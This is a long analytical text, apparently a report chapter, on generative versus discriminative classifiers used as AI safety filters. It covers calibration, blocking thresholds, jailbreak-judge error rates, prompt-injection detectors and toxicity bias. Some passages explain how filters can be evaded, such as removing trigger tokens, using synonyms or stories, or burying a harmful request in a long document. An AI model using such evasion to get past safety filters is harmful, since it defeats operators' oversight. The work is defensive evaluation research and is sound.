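Kasa and colleagues classify diffusion as generative in the published paper, but in an earlier workshop version they call both the masked and the diffusion classifier pseudo-generative. The earlier term is more accurate because both classifiers choose the label by predicting it from the text. If the diffusion classifier performs best, that is therefore evidence that learning to predict text helps, but not that classifying by Bayes' rule does.

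### Results by model size

With one layer, all five methods were close to random guessing on small training sets. As the data grew, only the encoder kept improving. Kasa and colleagues conclude that the two regimes do not appear in small models. Predicting text and predicting labels use the same weights, and a one-layer network probably has too few for both.

With six layers, the diffusion classifier did best on all nine datasets when training sets were small, but the encoder overtook it as the data grew. With twelve layers, both the diffusion and label-first classifiers beat the encoder on small training sets, but their lead shrank with more data. On large training sets, the masked classifier beat all the others on all nine datasets. The proposed explanation is that filling in hidden words acts as a kind of pretraining on the same texts, which guides the network towards weights that generalise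 better.

The two autoregressive classifiers differ only in the position of the label, so comparing them is the cleanest test of the generative approach. The label-first model was generally better on small training sets and the label-last model on large ones. The label-last results also varied more between runs when data was scarce. The training loss may explain part of this. For a 30-token tweet, the label is only one of the 31 tokens in the label-last model's loss, whereas the label-first model can learn what the label implies from every token of the text.

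The encoder's weakness on small training sets is harder to interpret because the methods did not train for equally long. The encoder made 30 passes over its training data, the autoregressive models up to 100 and the masked model 200, while the diffusion model made 200,000 weight updates regardless of the amount of data. If these schedules also applied to the small samples, an encoder with 128 examples made at most 120 updates, even with the smallest batch size tested, which is very few for a twelve-layer network that starts from random weights. The other methods' lead on small training sets may therefore come partly from longer training.

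### The hate-speech dataset

The dataset closest to a safety filter's task has about 25,000 tweets in three classes: hate speech, offensive but not hateful language, and neither. Its results followed the general pattern. Diffusion led on small samples with six layers, and the masked classifier led on the full data with twelve.

The scores are weak evidence of how well the classifiers detect hate speech. They are weighted F1 scores, which average the F1 of each class in proportion to its size. In the test set, 76.6 percent of tweets are offensive, 17.9 percent are neither and only 5.5 percent are hate speech. A classifier that labelled every tweet offensive would score about 0.66. One that classified every other tweet correctly but labelled all hate speech as offensive would score about 0.92. The curves in Kasa and colleagues' appendix run from about 0.65 to 0.90, so even the highest score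 could come from a classifier that missed all the hate speech.

The small training sets also contain very little hate speech. A random sample of 128 tweets would include about seven examples. An operator choosing a filter from such curves would need the true-positive rate for hate speech at a fixed false-positive rate.

### Random noise is not an attack

Kasa and colleagues also added noise to the test texts, either by dropping random tokens or by substituting random tokens from the vocabulary. They measured how much noise reduced each classifier's F1 by a given share of its peak. The table gives the noise needed for a 10 percent loss in twelve-layer models trained on the full data, averaged over the nine datasets.

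| Classifier | Tokens dropped | Tokens substituted |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 51.1% | 32.2% |
| Autoregressive, label first | 37.8% | 28.9% |
| Autoregressive, label last | 46.7% | 22.2% |
| Masked | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| Diffusion | 54.4% | 35.6% |

Diffusion tolerated the most noise, probably because it learns by restoring damaged text, but its lead over the encoder is small. All the averages are multiples of 10/9 of a point, which suggests that the noise rose in steps of 10 points. If so, diffusion's lead in each column is three steps in total across nine datasets. With six layers, the encoder tolerated more substitution than diffusion, 37.8 percent against 34.4.

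The label-first classifier's rank depends on the size of the loss being compared. It looks fragile in the table, particularly when tokens are missing, but under substitution it took 67.8 percent noise to cause a 30 percent loss, compared with 61.1 percent for the encoder. A random word is improbable under every label, so it may change the comparison between labels very little. The label-last classifier has to predict the label directly from the damaged text, and the authors attribute its steep drop under substitution to this.

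These tests are relevant to typing errors, badly scanned documents and cut-off messages, but an attacker doesn't make random changes. Suppose a filter flags a 20-token prompt because of two particular tokens, and would pass it if both were missing. Dropping two tokens at random removes that pair once in 190 tries on average, so the filter looks robust. An attacker who knows the pair can remove it on the first try, and one who doesn't can try all 190 pairs.

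An attacker also needs the request to keep its meaning so that the language model behind the filter can answer it. Replacing a third of the tokens at random would usually ruin the request. A jailbreak might instead replace a few words with synonyms or put the request inside a story, and these changes need not resemble random noise. The noise results also do not measure dependence on spurious features. *Generative vs Discriminative?*, a 2026 study by Kasa, Raavi and colleagues from the same group, found that generative classifiers have no inherent advantage in this respect.

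### Calibration and speed

On SST-5, a set of movie reviews with five grades of sentiment, the twelve-layer encoder was well calibrated at every training-set size, while the masked classifier reached similar calibration only with a lot of data. Kasa and colleagues attribute the encoder's result to its loss, which directly rewards good label probabilities, whereas the other methods' losses mostly reward predicting words well.

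When data was scarce, the twelve-layer label-first classifier was better calibrated than the label-last one on seven of the nine datasets. This is fairly weak evidence, because if the two were equally good, label first would still do better on seven or more datasets about 9 percent of the time. The comparison also covers only these two variants, not the encoder. An operator who needs trustworthy probabilities from a model trained from scratch would still have more reason to choose the encoder.

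Larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones, and sometimes worse. The better-performing version of the diffusion classifier produced only a label, without usable probabilities. This is a serious drawback for a filter, because the operator can't adjust a threshold to trade missed harms against false alarms.

Diffusion was also slow, taking 24.8 seconds to process a batch of 1,024 texts of 128 tokens, compared with 1.3 seconds for the largest encoder and 2.1 seconds for the label-first classifier. A filter has to check every message before the user sees an answer, so diffusion's extra noise tolerance would hardly justify taking about 19 times as long as the encoder.

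### What pretraining changes

Today's guard models start from language models already trained on billions of words, which weakens the main argument for the generative approach on small training sets. With 128 tweets of 30 tokens each, a discriminative encoder trained from scratch has only 128 labels to learn from, while a generative classifier also learns from about 3,800 tokens of text. If both are pretrained, those extra tokens add almost nothing to what the models have already learned about language, and the discriminative classifier only has to learn how existing features relate to the label.

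Kasa and colleagues tested this with two pretrained models of similar size. They fine-tuned BERT, which reads text in both directions, as an encoder, and GPT-2, which reads from left to right, as a label-first classifier. The two regimes disappeared, and on most datasets the encoder was better at every training-set size, including the smallest.

This is decent evidence that pretraining removes much of the generative advantage, but BERT and GPT-2 also differ in their training texts, their pretraining tasks and the direction in which they process text, so BERT's win may not come from being discriminative. A pretrained encoder also needs far fewer updates than one that starts from random weights, so a short training schedule would have hurt it less. A better test would fine-tune the same pretrained model both as a generative classifier and as a discriminative one.

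The paper also cites Zheng and colleagues as showing that pretraining eliminates the two regimes for images. That overstates the result, since naive Bayes still did better with little training data in 8 of the 14 combinations of network and dataset that Zheng and colleagues tested. Pretraining gives both classifiers good features, but they can still differ in how many labeled examples they need to learn to classify from those features.

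*Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) avoids comparing different models by using GPT-2 with frozen weights for both the discriminative and generative methods. To classify a movie review, the discriminative method compares the probabilities of "It was great" and "It was terrible" following the review, while the generative method compares the probabilities of the review following each of those sentences. In both methods, the model is also given 16 labelled examples.

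Over eleven datasets of reviews, questions, news and similar texts, the best generative method beat the best discriminative one by 3.1 percentage points on average. In the worst case over different label wordings and samples of examples, the lead was 7.2 points. So the generative direction can still help after pretraining, at least when the model learns from examples in its prompt. Min and colleagues also tried methods that train a small number of weights. They recommend a generative version when examples are few, classes are unbalanced or new labels appear later, all common conditions for a safety filter.

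GPT-2 was poor at predicting labels from examples. On one set of movie reviews, the discriminative method classified 80.3 percent correctly with no examples but only 66.8 percent with 16 examples in the prompt, even after a correction for the model's bias toward certain labels regardless of the text. The generative method reached 85.0 percent with the same examples.

Current models use examples much better. In *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026), all ten language models tested did best with examples in the prompt. The best of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, beat every fine-tuned encoder, although the language models were 10 to 1,000 times slower. The language models and the encoders were both used as discriminative classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show how well a generative method would do with a current model. But it does mean that a generative method now has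 much stronger competition than in 2021.

### Where the generative classifier now needs more labels

When only one of the two classifiers is pretrained, the order of the two regimes can reverse. Sada (2026), in *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, compared a variant of naive Bayes with large language models, which were discriminative because they directly answered which label fits. On news topics, naive Bayes needed around 10,000 labelled examples to match the language models. It eventually reached 89.1 percent accuracy, about the same as a 27-billion-parameter model that had seen no labelled examples. On Amazon reviews, naive Bayes stayed behind at every training-set size, with 88.2 percent accuracy against 98.0 percent for a language model given no examples.

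The language models' pretraining data may have included the Amazon reviews. On a sentiment task where this was less likely, naive Bayes beat them, 81.7 percent to 73.0. A new style of jailbreak may also be missing from the pretraining data. In that case, a few thousand labeled examples could help a filter more than the model's general knowledge, whichever kind of classifier is trained on them.

Pretrained models also seem to need direct training on the decision when plenty of labels are available. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) compared ways of fine-tuning small Qwen3 models on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage. With 1.7 billion parameters, a model with a classification layer was correct 90.8 percent of the time, and one that wrote out the label was correct 89.3 percent of the time. Another version, which learned only to continue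 the passage with the correct ending and scored each option by its probability, reached 66.8 percent at best.

Like a generative classifier, that last version relies on the probability of text, but it has no separate models for right and wrong endings. The difference between the two discriminative versions shrank as model size increased, from 2.5 points at 0.6 billion parameters to a statistically insignificant 0.3 points at 4 billion. So it may matter little whether a guard model gives its verdict through a classification layer or by writing a word such as "unsafe".

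The one comparison on safety data points the other way, since LLaDA-Guard did better when it scored the text than when it predicted the label. But Lek and colleagues measured accuracy after full fine-tuning, which favoured text scoring, so their result doesn't show which approach would need fewer labels.

None of these comparisons varies the number of labelled harmful prompts while training the same pretrained model both generatively and discriminatively. Until someone does that, an operator with few labels has good reason to start with a discriminative classifier built on a strong pretrained model. The results from models trained from scratch are a better guide for languages or text formats that are rare in pretraining data. But in those results the generative advantage appeared only in the six- and twelve-layer models, so it would not help an operator who can run only a very small filter.

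## Turning filter scores into probabilities and thresholds

An operator choosing a blocking threshold has to account for how rare harmful prompts are. Suppose a filter catches 95 percent of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, and 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 are harmful, and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless prompts, so only 95 of its 1,094 flags, about 9 percent, are correct.

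Bayes' rule gives the same answer when applied to the alarm instead of the text. An alarm is 95 times as likely for a harmful prompt as for a harmless one, so it raises the odds of harm from 1:999 to about 1:10.5. For half the alarms to be right, this filter could flag only about 1 in 1,050 harmless prompts.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar calculation for a defence that stops 90 percent of attacks and interrupts 1 percent of benign interactions. If 1 interaction in 100 is an attack, 47.6 percent of the defence's interventions are against real attacks. That share falls to 8.3 percent if 1 interaction in 1,000 is an attack. The area under the ROC curve, the usual measure of how well a detector ranks attacks above benign cases, is the same in both situations. The paper suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of interactions.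 A chatbot operator could likewise use its strictest filter only for prompts about explosives or pathogens.

### Choosing the cut-off

If a filter's probabilities are calibrated, an operator can set the blocking threshold by deciding how bad each type of error is. Suppose the operator considers one missed harmful prompt as bad as 20 wrongly blocked ones. If p is the probability that a prompt is harmful, blocking is the better choice when 20 × p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/21 (about 0.048). But if only 1 in 500 of the prompts that score 0.048 is harmful, the operator blocks 499 harmless prompts at that score for each harmful one.

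An operator who doesn't trust the probabilities can run the filter on a sample of harmless prompts and set the cut-off at the score that 1 percent of them exceed. This only requires harmful texts to score higher than harmless ones, but the sample has to resemble real traffic and be fairly large. With 1,000 harmless prompts, a 1 percent rate means about 10 false alarms, and chance would typically change that count by 3. Measuring a rate of 0.1 percent equally well takes 10,000 prompts.

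The method also fails if too many scores are at the extremes. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested a fine-tuned Llama model on nine sets of prompts and answers, with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the model caught 13.8 percent of harmful texts with reasoning and 40.0 percent without it. Reasoning had pushed most scores, including many wrong ones, close to 0 or 1. In one example, the model's estimate of the probability that a safe prompt was harmful rose from 9 to 99 percent as it wrote its reasoning.

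In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found the same problem in a reasoning guard for text and images. The guard put 99.8 percent of its scores at 0 or 1, and at a 1 percent false-positive rate it kept only about a tenth of its true-positive rate. All these guards are discriminative, but rounding can cause the same problem in a generative classifier. Log-odds of 20 and 60 both display as a probability of 1.000, so the operator should set the cut-off on the log-odds.

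### Evidence counted twice

A generative classifier becomes overconfident if it treats related pieces of evidence as independent. In the opening example, the prompt about a neighbour's account had evidence of +6.0 and prior log-odds of −4.6, which gave a probability of 0.80. If the classifier counted all that evidence twice, the evidence would total +12.0 and the probability would be 0.999. The operator would then expect fewer than 1 in 1,000 such alarms to be false, when 1 in 5 would be.

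Double counting also creates false alarms. A prompt with evidence of +3.0 has a true probability of harm of 0.17, but doubling the evidence raises it to 0.80. If a filter doubled the evidence for every text, the ranking would stay the same and a cut-off based on the false-positive rate would still work. In practice, double counting raises the score more for a prompt that repeats a phrase or uses several words for one idea, so that prompt can score higher than a more harmful one.

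Naive Bayes makes this mistake by design, as it did with "pipe" and "bomb". A class-conditional language model can avoid it. If "bomb" always follows "pipe", both the harmful-text and the harmless-text model should give "bomb" a probability near 1 after "pipe", so the word barely changes the filter's score.

Real models do this imperfectly. Suppose the harmless-text model was trained on little chemistry and gives chemical terms slightly too low a probability. Each chemical term in a student's question then adds a little evidence of harm, although all of it comes from the same gap in the training data.

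### Long texts

Small errors like these matter more as texts get longer. If the classifier overstates the evidence by an average of 0.03 per token, the total error is 0.6 for a 20-token prompt and 15 for a 500-token one. With a prior of 1 in 100 and no real evidence either way, the short prompt would get a probability of 0.02 and the long one more than 0.9999. Independent errors that are as often positive as negative partly cancel, so their total would grow only about fivefold between those two lengths, compared with 25-fold for the constant bias.

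A long document can also hide a harmful request. If a ten-token request with evidence of +6.0 sits inside a document whose other 490 tokens each subtract 0.02, the total is −3.8 and the document passes. Scoring the document in shorter passages would expose the request, but each extra passage adds another chance of a false alarm.

A common remedy is to divide the log-likelihood ratio by the number of tokens. This stops the score from growing with length, but it also discards evidence, because a long text that is harmful throughout warrants more confidence than a short one. With the same total of +6.0, an 8-token prompt would score 0.75 and an 80-token prompt 0.075. The average is also no longer a log-odds, so the operator can't add the prior to it directly.

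In LLaDA-Guard, Lek and colleagues keep the sum. They hide only 15 percent of the tokens at a time, so they multiply the result by about 6.7 to estimate the total for the whole text. This also magnifies the random variation from the choice of hidden tokens. Averaging over several random selections consistently reduced the calibration error on validation data, but required more computation.

### Fitting a scale

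Another remedy is to multiply the log-likelihood ratio by the constant that maximizes the probability of the labels in a held-out set. If the classifier counted all the evidence exactly twice, the fitted constant would be 0.5. Temperature scaling, the most common version for discriminative classifiers, divides the final log-odds by one number, T. A T above 1 moves all probabilities towards 0.5. Because T is positive, scaling doesn't change the ranking of texts or the sign of their log-odds, so no probability crosses 0.5.

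For a generative classifier, the evidence has to be scaled before the prior is added. In the doubled example, the evidence is +12.0 and the prior is −4.6, so the final log-odds are 7.4. Dividing this total by 2 gives 3.7, or a probability of 0.98, which is too high because the prior has been halved too. Halving only the evidence and then adding the prior gives 1.4, or the correct probability of 0.80.

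A single constant can't correct errors that vary from prompt to prompt. If the scores reflect the right amount of evidence for short prompts but twice the right amount for long ones, the best compromise is wrong for both. The operator could fit a different constant for each range of lengths, but would need labelled harmful texts in each range.

### When the share of harmful traffic changes

Generative classifiers have an advantage here because their prior is separate. If the share of harmful prompts falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the operator only has to subtract 2.3 from every score, which lowers the probability that the prompt about the neighbour's account is harmful from 0.80 to 0.29.

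The same correction works for a discriminative classifier if its developers disclose the share of harmful texts in its training data. Its log-odds contain the evidence from the text plus the log-odds of that share, so the operator can replace one share with the other:

corrected log-odds = classifier's log-odds − training log-odds + traffic log-odds

Suppose half the training prompts were harmful, so the training log-odds are 0. The classifier gives a prompt a 0.95 probability of being harmful, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.9. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful in real traffic, the corrected log-odds are −4.0 and the probability is about 0.02.

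Both corrections assume that only the share of harmful prompts changes, while harmful and harmless prompts each look as they did in training. This assumption fails when a new style of jailbreak appears, or when the training set is full of harmless prompts that developers chose because they look dangerous. Most real traffic is easier to recognise as harmless than those prompts are, so a score of 0.95 could mean considerably more than a 2 percent chance of harm.

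The scores must also be calibrated before they are corrected. If the generative classifier had overstated its evidence as +12.0, twice the correct value, correcting for a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would lower its probability only from 0.999 to 0.994, when the right answer is 0.29. The discriminative correction similarly requires probabilities that were accurate for the training mix.

LLaDA-Guard falls between the two cases because its loss is partly discriminative. Lek and colleagues used equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, so the training log-odds were 0. With a different mix, the score would probably have included some of the prior, and an operator who then added a prior would have counted it twice.

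### Estimating the share from the filter's own verdicts

An operator who doesn't know the share of harmful prompts can estimate it from how often the filter raises an alarm:

share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The filter at the start of this section flags 1.094 percent of prompts, and the formula correctly estimates that 0.1 percent of prompts are harmful. But if the filter's false-positive rate were really 0.9 percent, the same flag rate would imply that 0.2 percent are harmful, and at 1.1 percent the estimate would be negative. When harm is this rare, having people label a random sample of traffic is safer, although the sample has to be large.

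The correction is more useful for jailbreak research, where harmful answers are common. Researchers usually report how often an attack succeeds, using an automated judge to classify the answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects such scores for the judge's error rates and adds confidence intervals that also account for uncertainty in those rates.

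In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) shows how large the errors can be by comparing four judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 596 answers. Gao calls this calibration, but it measures agreement with human labels, not the accuracy of probabilities. One judge was a classifier fine-tuned for the task, and the others were small chat models prompted to say whether an answer was harmful. The human annotators labeled about 45 percent of the answers harmful. The last column is calculated from Gao's other figures.

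| Judge | Share of alarms that were right | True-positive rate | Attack success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The same answers would therefore give success rates from 3 to 53 percent. Gao didn't tune the prompts, and larger models might well do better, so these figures are weak evidence about the best current judges. But they show that a judge can be right about most of the answers it flags and still miss nearly all of those it should flag.

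To correct attack success rates measured with the classifier, Gao recommends multiplying them by 0.835, the share of flagged answers that were actually harmful. This works only if about 45 percent of answers are harmful, as in this dataset. The classifier's false-positive rate was about 16 percent, so if a defence let 5 percent of attacks succeed, the classifier would flag about 20 percent of answers. Multiplying by 0.835 gives 17 percent. The formula above gives the correct 5 percent because it uses error rates that don't depend on how common harmful answers are.

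### How well calibrated are guard models?

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guards on 12 public datasets. Average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4 to 28.5 percent on prompts and from 11.4 to 28.0 percent on answers. Most guards were overconfident, giving many verdicts with at least 90 percent confidence. Even accurate guards could be poorly calibrated, as when WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 percent but an ECE of 34.9 percent on a set of jailbreak prompts.

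Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each guard on one small dataset, XSTest, and applied it to the other datasets. This helped only a little. Llama Guard's average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts fell from 28.5 to 26.3 percent and WildGuard's from 14.4 to 14.0, but that of MD-Judge, the best guard on answers, rose from 11.4 to 14.5.

They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It runs the guard on an empty input and subtracts the resulting log-odds from every score, much like the prior correction above. This helped most guards on prompts but badly hurt WildGuard, which gave a blank prompt a 99.5 percent probability of being safe. The correction therefore added 5.3 to the log-odds of harm for every text. WildGuard's ECE fell from 6.3 to 0.1 percent on a set of harmful requests but rose from 33.8 to 58.7 percent on OpenAI's moderation data. A blank prompt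 is safe, so a guard's confidence that it is safe is a poor estimate of the guard's bias.

Temperature scaling works much better when the held-out data match the test data. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran six general-purpose language models on seven safety datasets with about 200 texts each, half of them harmful. All six were overconfident. Fitting one temperature per model on half the texts reduced ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. In Na's tests, one temperature reduced the ECE of a guard that gives its verdict without reasoning from 4.3 to 1.5 percent. Changing the guard's training can help too. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) used training meant to make scores depend on meaning, and reports reductions of 35 to 40 percent for Llama Guard models on one dataset of answers.

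A filter with a low expected calibration error (ECE) can still classify texts badly. Among the five models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 12.7 percent, but missed 54 percent of harmful texts. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 3.0 percent on harmful texts but 73.0 percent on harmless ones, because it flagged nearly everything. Operators should therefore measure calibration separately for harmful and harmless texts.

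*The Reliability Paradox* (Bihani and Rayz) reports that well-calibrated text classifiers often rely heavily on words that merely correlate with a label. On news topics, five fine-tuned models all had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 1 percent, yet 92 to 97 percent of their predictions depended on such words. The measure of reliance is crude because it also counts words that are good evidence, such as "awesome" in a positive review. On hate speech, the models relied on such words about as often but had ECEs of 36 to 48 percent, so this reliance is not consistently linked to good calibration.

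Calibration also can't recover attacks that a filter has failed to recognise. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text with instructions meant to take over an application built on a language model. On 47,611 cases, the larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed 93.2 percent of attacks at a cut-off of 0.5, and gave the missed ones an average probability of 1.1 percent of being attacks. Temperature scaling raised that average to 28.7 percent and lowered ECE from 82.1 to 57.1 percent, but the detector still missed the same 39,119 attacks.

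Jev, a commercial model that its developer trained to give calibrated probabilities, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 54.1 percent. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, none of the four systems tested caught more than 12.5 percent of attacks. These figures come from an unusual set of test cases, in which 88 percent are attacks and about three quarters come from one benchmark.

Lan and colleagues also tried sending uncertain cases to GPT-5.5 for review. To miss no more than 1 percent of attacks, each detector had to refer more than 91 percent of all inputs, and the combined system still blocked over 40 percent of harmless ones. This was partly because the reviewer's cut-off was so low that it flagged 98.6 percent of harmless texts in the calibration data. Deferring can work well with better scores. When Na's guard deferred the half of cases where it was least confident, its error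 rate on the rest fell from 17.2 to 5.5 percent.

All these guards are discriminative. The main evidence on a generative guard comes from Lek and colleagues, who compared LLaDA-Guard with 12 discriminative guards on seven safety datasets. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, at 8.75 percent, compared with 9.51 percent for Llama Guard 3 and up to 25.77 percent for the others. But it had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven datasets, and on OpenAI's moderation data its ECE was 16.0 percent, more than twice that of Llama Guard 3.

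This is good evidence that a filter that compares likelihoods can be reasonably well calibrated, but weaker evidence that the generative approach is the reason. The loss term that fits the score to the labels penalises overconfidence directly, and a filter made of two separately trained language models would have no such penalty. Lek and colleagues did not report ECE for the same weights used discriminatively.

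### Compressing a classifier can move its scores

A cut-off that suits the original model may not suit a compressed copy. In *Post-Training Quantization of Generative and Discriminative LSTM Text Classifiers*, Rahaman, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained small generative and discriminative recurrent networks on news topics and encyclopedia entries, then stored the networks' numbers in 3 to 8 bits instead of 32. They use "calibration" in a different sense, to mean running sample texts through the network to find the range of values that the low-precision numbers must cover. They report accuracy but not ECE.

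At full numerical precision, the discriminative classifier was slightly more accurate than the generative one, scoring 89.5 percent against 89.0 on news and 97.6 against 95.9 on encyclopedia entries. Its accuracy stayed largely stable as precision fell, with moderate losses at 3 bits. The generative classifier's accuracy declined noticeably below 6 bits when the sample texts were a random quarter of the training data, but fell by less than 4 percent at 3 bits when the sample had equal numbers of texts from each class.

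Rahaman and colleagues attribute the difference to class imbalance, but that is doubtful for this comparison because both datasets have classes of equal size, so a large random sample would be almost balanced. A more direct experiment left whole classes out of the sample. The generative classifier then lost accuracy sharply at 5 bits and below, most of all when the sample contained only one class, while the discriminative classifier declined more gradually.

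A one-class sample is a realistic risk for a safety filter, because if 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the ordinary traffic an operator might use to compress a generative filter is almost entirely harmless. Compression also lowered the probabilities that the generative classifier gave to the test texts. An equal reduction under both labels cancels out in the log-likelihood ratio, but an unequal one shifts the scores, and the shift can grow with the length of the text. The operator should therefore include labelled harmful prompts in the sample and remeasure both error rates on the compressed filter before reusing the old cut-off.

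## Toxicity detection on CivilComments: two studies that disagree

A toxicity classifier may wrongly flag many comments that mention a minority because comments about that minority were often toxic in its training data. Two studies used the CivilComments dataset to test whether generative classifiers are less prone to this error. In 2025, Li and colleagues found that a generative classifier did better than discriminative ones on the group of comments where each did worst, but in a 2026 workshop paper, Kasa and colleagues found that a generative classifier did worse.

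### Comments that mention an identity

The comments come from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for online articles that closed in 2017 and released its 1.8 million comments for research. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, then asked at least ten annotators to rate each comment's toxicity, as *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) describes.

Most researchers use the version of CivilComments in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing classifiers under distribution shift. It has 448,000 comments, and annotators decided by majority vote whether each one is toxic and which of eight identities it mentions. The comments that mention each identity form a toxic group and a non-toxic group, which makes 16 groups. Accuracy is the true-positive rate on a toxic group and 100 percent minus the false-positive rate on a non-toxic group. Worst-group accuracy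 is the lowest accuracy among the 16 groups.

The table shows the share of test comments about each identity that are toxic, calculated from the counts in *WILDS*. The last two columns give results for a small pretrained encoder trained to balance its errors on toxic and non-toxic comments.

| Identity mentioned | Share of comments that are toxic | Non-toxic comments passed | Toxic comments caught |
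|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 31.5% | 72.2% | 79.6% |
| White | 28.2% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| LGBTQ | 27.5% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Muslim | 23.3% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Male | 15.4% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Other religions | 14.9% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Female | 13.8% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Christian | 9.4% | 92.6% | 69.2% |

The classifier made the most false alarms on the identities that appear most often in toxic comments. It flagged 28 percent of the non-toxic comments that mention Black people, but only 7 percent of those that mention Christians. This is consistent with the classifier treating identity words as evidence of toxicity. Comments about some groups may also be harder to classify because annotators disagree about them more often.

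In CivilComments, identity words help predict toxicity. The odds of toxicity are 4.4 times as high for comments that mention Black people as for those that mention Christians. A generative classifier will learn this association too, so to avoid false alarms it has to learn enough about the rest of the comment to outweigh the identity word.

### Better on the worst group, worse on average

Li and colleagues trained all their classifiers from scratch, so that none had an advantage from pretraining. The table shows their main results on CivilComments.

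| Classifier | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, standard training | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Encoder, equal sampling of both classes | 90.1% | 58.1% |
| Autoregressive, learns only the label | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Autoregressive, learns the text and then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Autoregressive, label first (generative) | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier had the highest worst-group accuracy, 8 points above the encoder with standard training. Two other discriminative methods designed to counter spurious features reached 49.4 and 55.6 percent. The generative classifier led the best discriminative method, which samples toxic and non-toxic comments equally, by only 3.3 points, and its average accuracy was 10 points lower.

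The three autoregressive classifiers have the same architecture and number of parameters, so network size can't explain the differences between them. Li and colleagues also test whether the benefit comes from learning to predict text. The fourth classifier learns to predict text but still chooses the label through P(label | text), and it does no better than the third. Li and colleagues therefore reject the idea that predicting text simply gives the network better features.

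In this matched test, the generative classifier led the discriminative one by almost 26 points. Switching the discriminative classifier to an encoder architecture cuts that lead by about two thirds.

The same paper has stronger results on images. On Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, the generative classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 79.4 percent, against 32.9 percent for the best discriminative method, and its average accuracy was also higher. The other four datasets are all images, so the paper's evidence for text comes only from CivilComments.

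### What the gradients show

Li and colleagues suggest that discriminative classifiers stop learning too early. Once a shortcut lets the classifier label most training examples correctly and confidently, those examples have almost no loss and barely change the weights. A generative classifier still has to predict every word, so it keeps learning from those examples.

To test this, they measured each example's gradient, which indicates how strongly the example pushes the weights to change. In the discriminative classifier, the gradient for the majority of comments quickly fell to almost zero. The gradient for a minority group, toxic comments that mention Black people, started high and fell later. In the generative classifier, the two groups had similar gradients throughout training, and both rose slightly.

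This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show what the generative classifier was learning. As the paper notes, a model can always make a single text a little more probable, so the gradient would stay high even if the model were only learning names and turns of phrase. Toxic comments that mention Black people are also an odd choice of minority group, because the identity word points to the correct label in those comments and misleads on the non-toxic ones. The discriminative classifier's high early gradient may therefore come more from the rarity of toxic comments than from identity words.

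### A Gaussian example where either method can win

Li and colleagues also compared linear discriminant analysis with logistic regression on artificial data. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and three kinds of features:

- A core feature, which follows a bell curve centred on y with a standard deviation of 0.15. It separates the classes almost perfectly.
- A spurious feature, which equals y × B in 90 percent of examples and −y × B in the rest. The number B sets its size.
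- About a thousand noise features, which have nothing to do with the label.

When features are independent within each class, discriminant analysis weights each one by the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class. The core feature's means differ by 2 and its variance is 0.15², or 0.0225, so its weight is 88.9. The spurious feature's means differ by 1.6B and its variance is 0.36B², so its weight is 4.4/B. Since the spurious feature is always B or −B, it moves the score by only 4.4 in either direction. A typical core feature value moves the score by 88.9, which far outweighs the spurious feature when the two conflict.

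The result changes if the core feature is less reliable. If its standard deviation is 0.6, a typical core feature moves the score by only 5.6. When the spurious feature points the other way, the score averages 1.1 on the correct side, with a standard deviation of 3.3. Discriminant analysis would then mislabel about 37 percent of these minority examples, even with unlimited training data.

The simulations followed the same pattern. When the core feature was reliable, discriminant analysis put almost no weight on the spurious feature after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to stop relying on it. When the core feature was less reliable, discriminant analysis was consistently less accurate than logistic regression, overall and on the minority examples.

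Li and colleagues then used 32 training examples to map which method does better as the noise and the size of the spurious feature vary. When the noise is strong, discriminant analysis usually has higher average and minority accuracy, because logistic regression fits the noise. When the noise is weak, logistic regression has higher accuracy on both measures. In between, if the spurious feature is prominent enough, logistic regression has higher average accuracy and discriminant analysis has higher minority accuracy. Li and colleagues' CivilComments results fit this last pattern.

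It's hard to place a real text dataset on such a map. Toxicity is probably closer to the unreliable core feature, since people can be abusive through sarcasm or allusion and annotators often disagree, whereas an identity word is easy to recognise. If so, the example supports generative toxicity filters less than its main result suggests.

### Matched small networks

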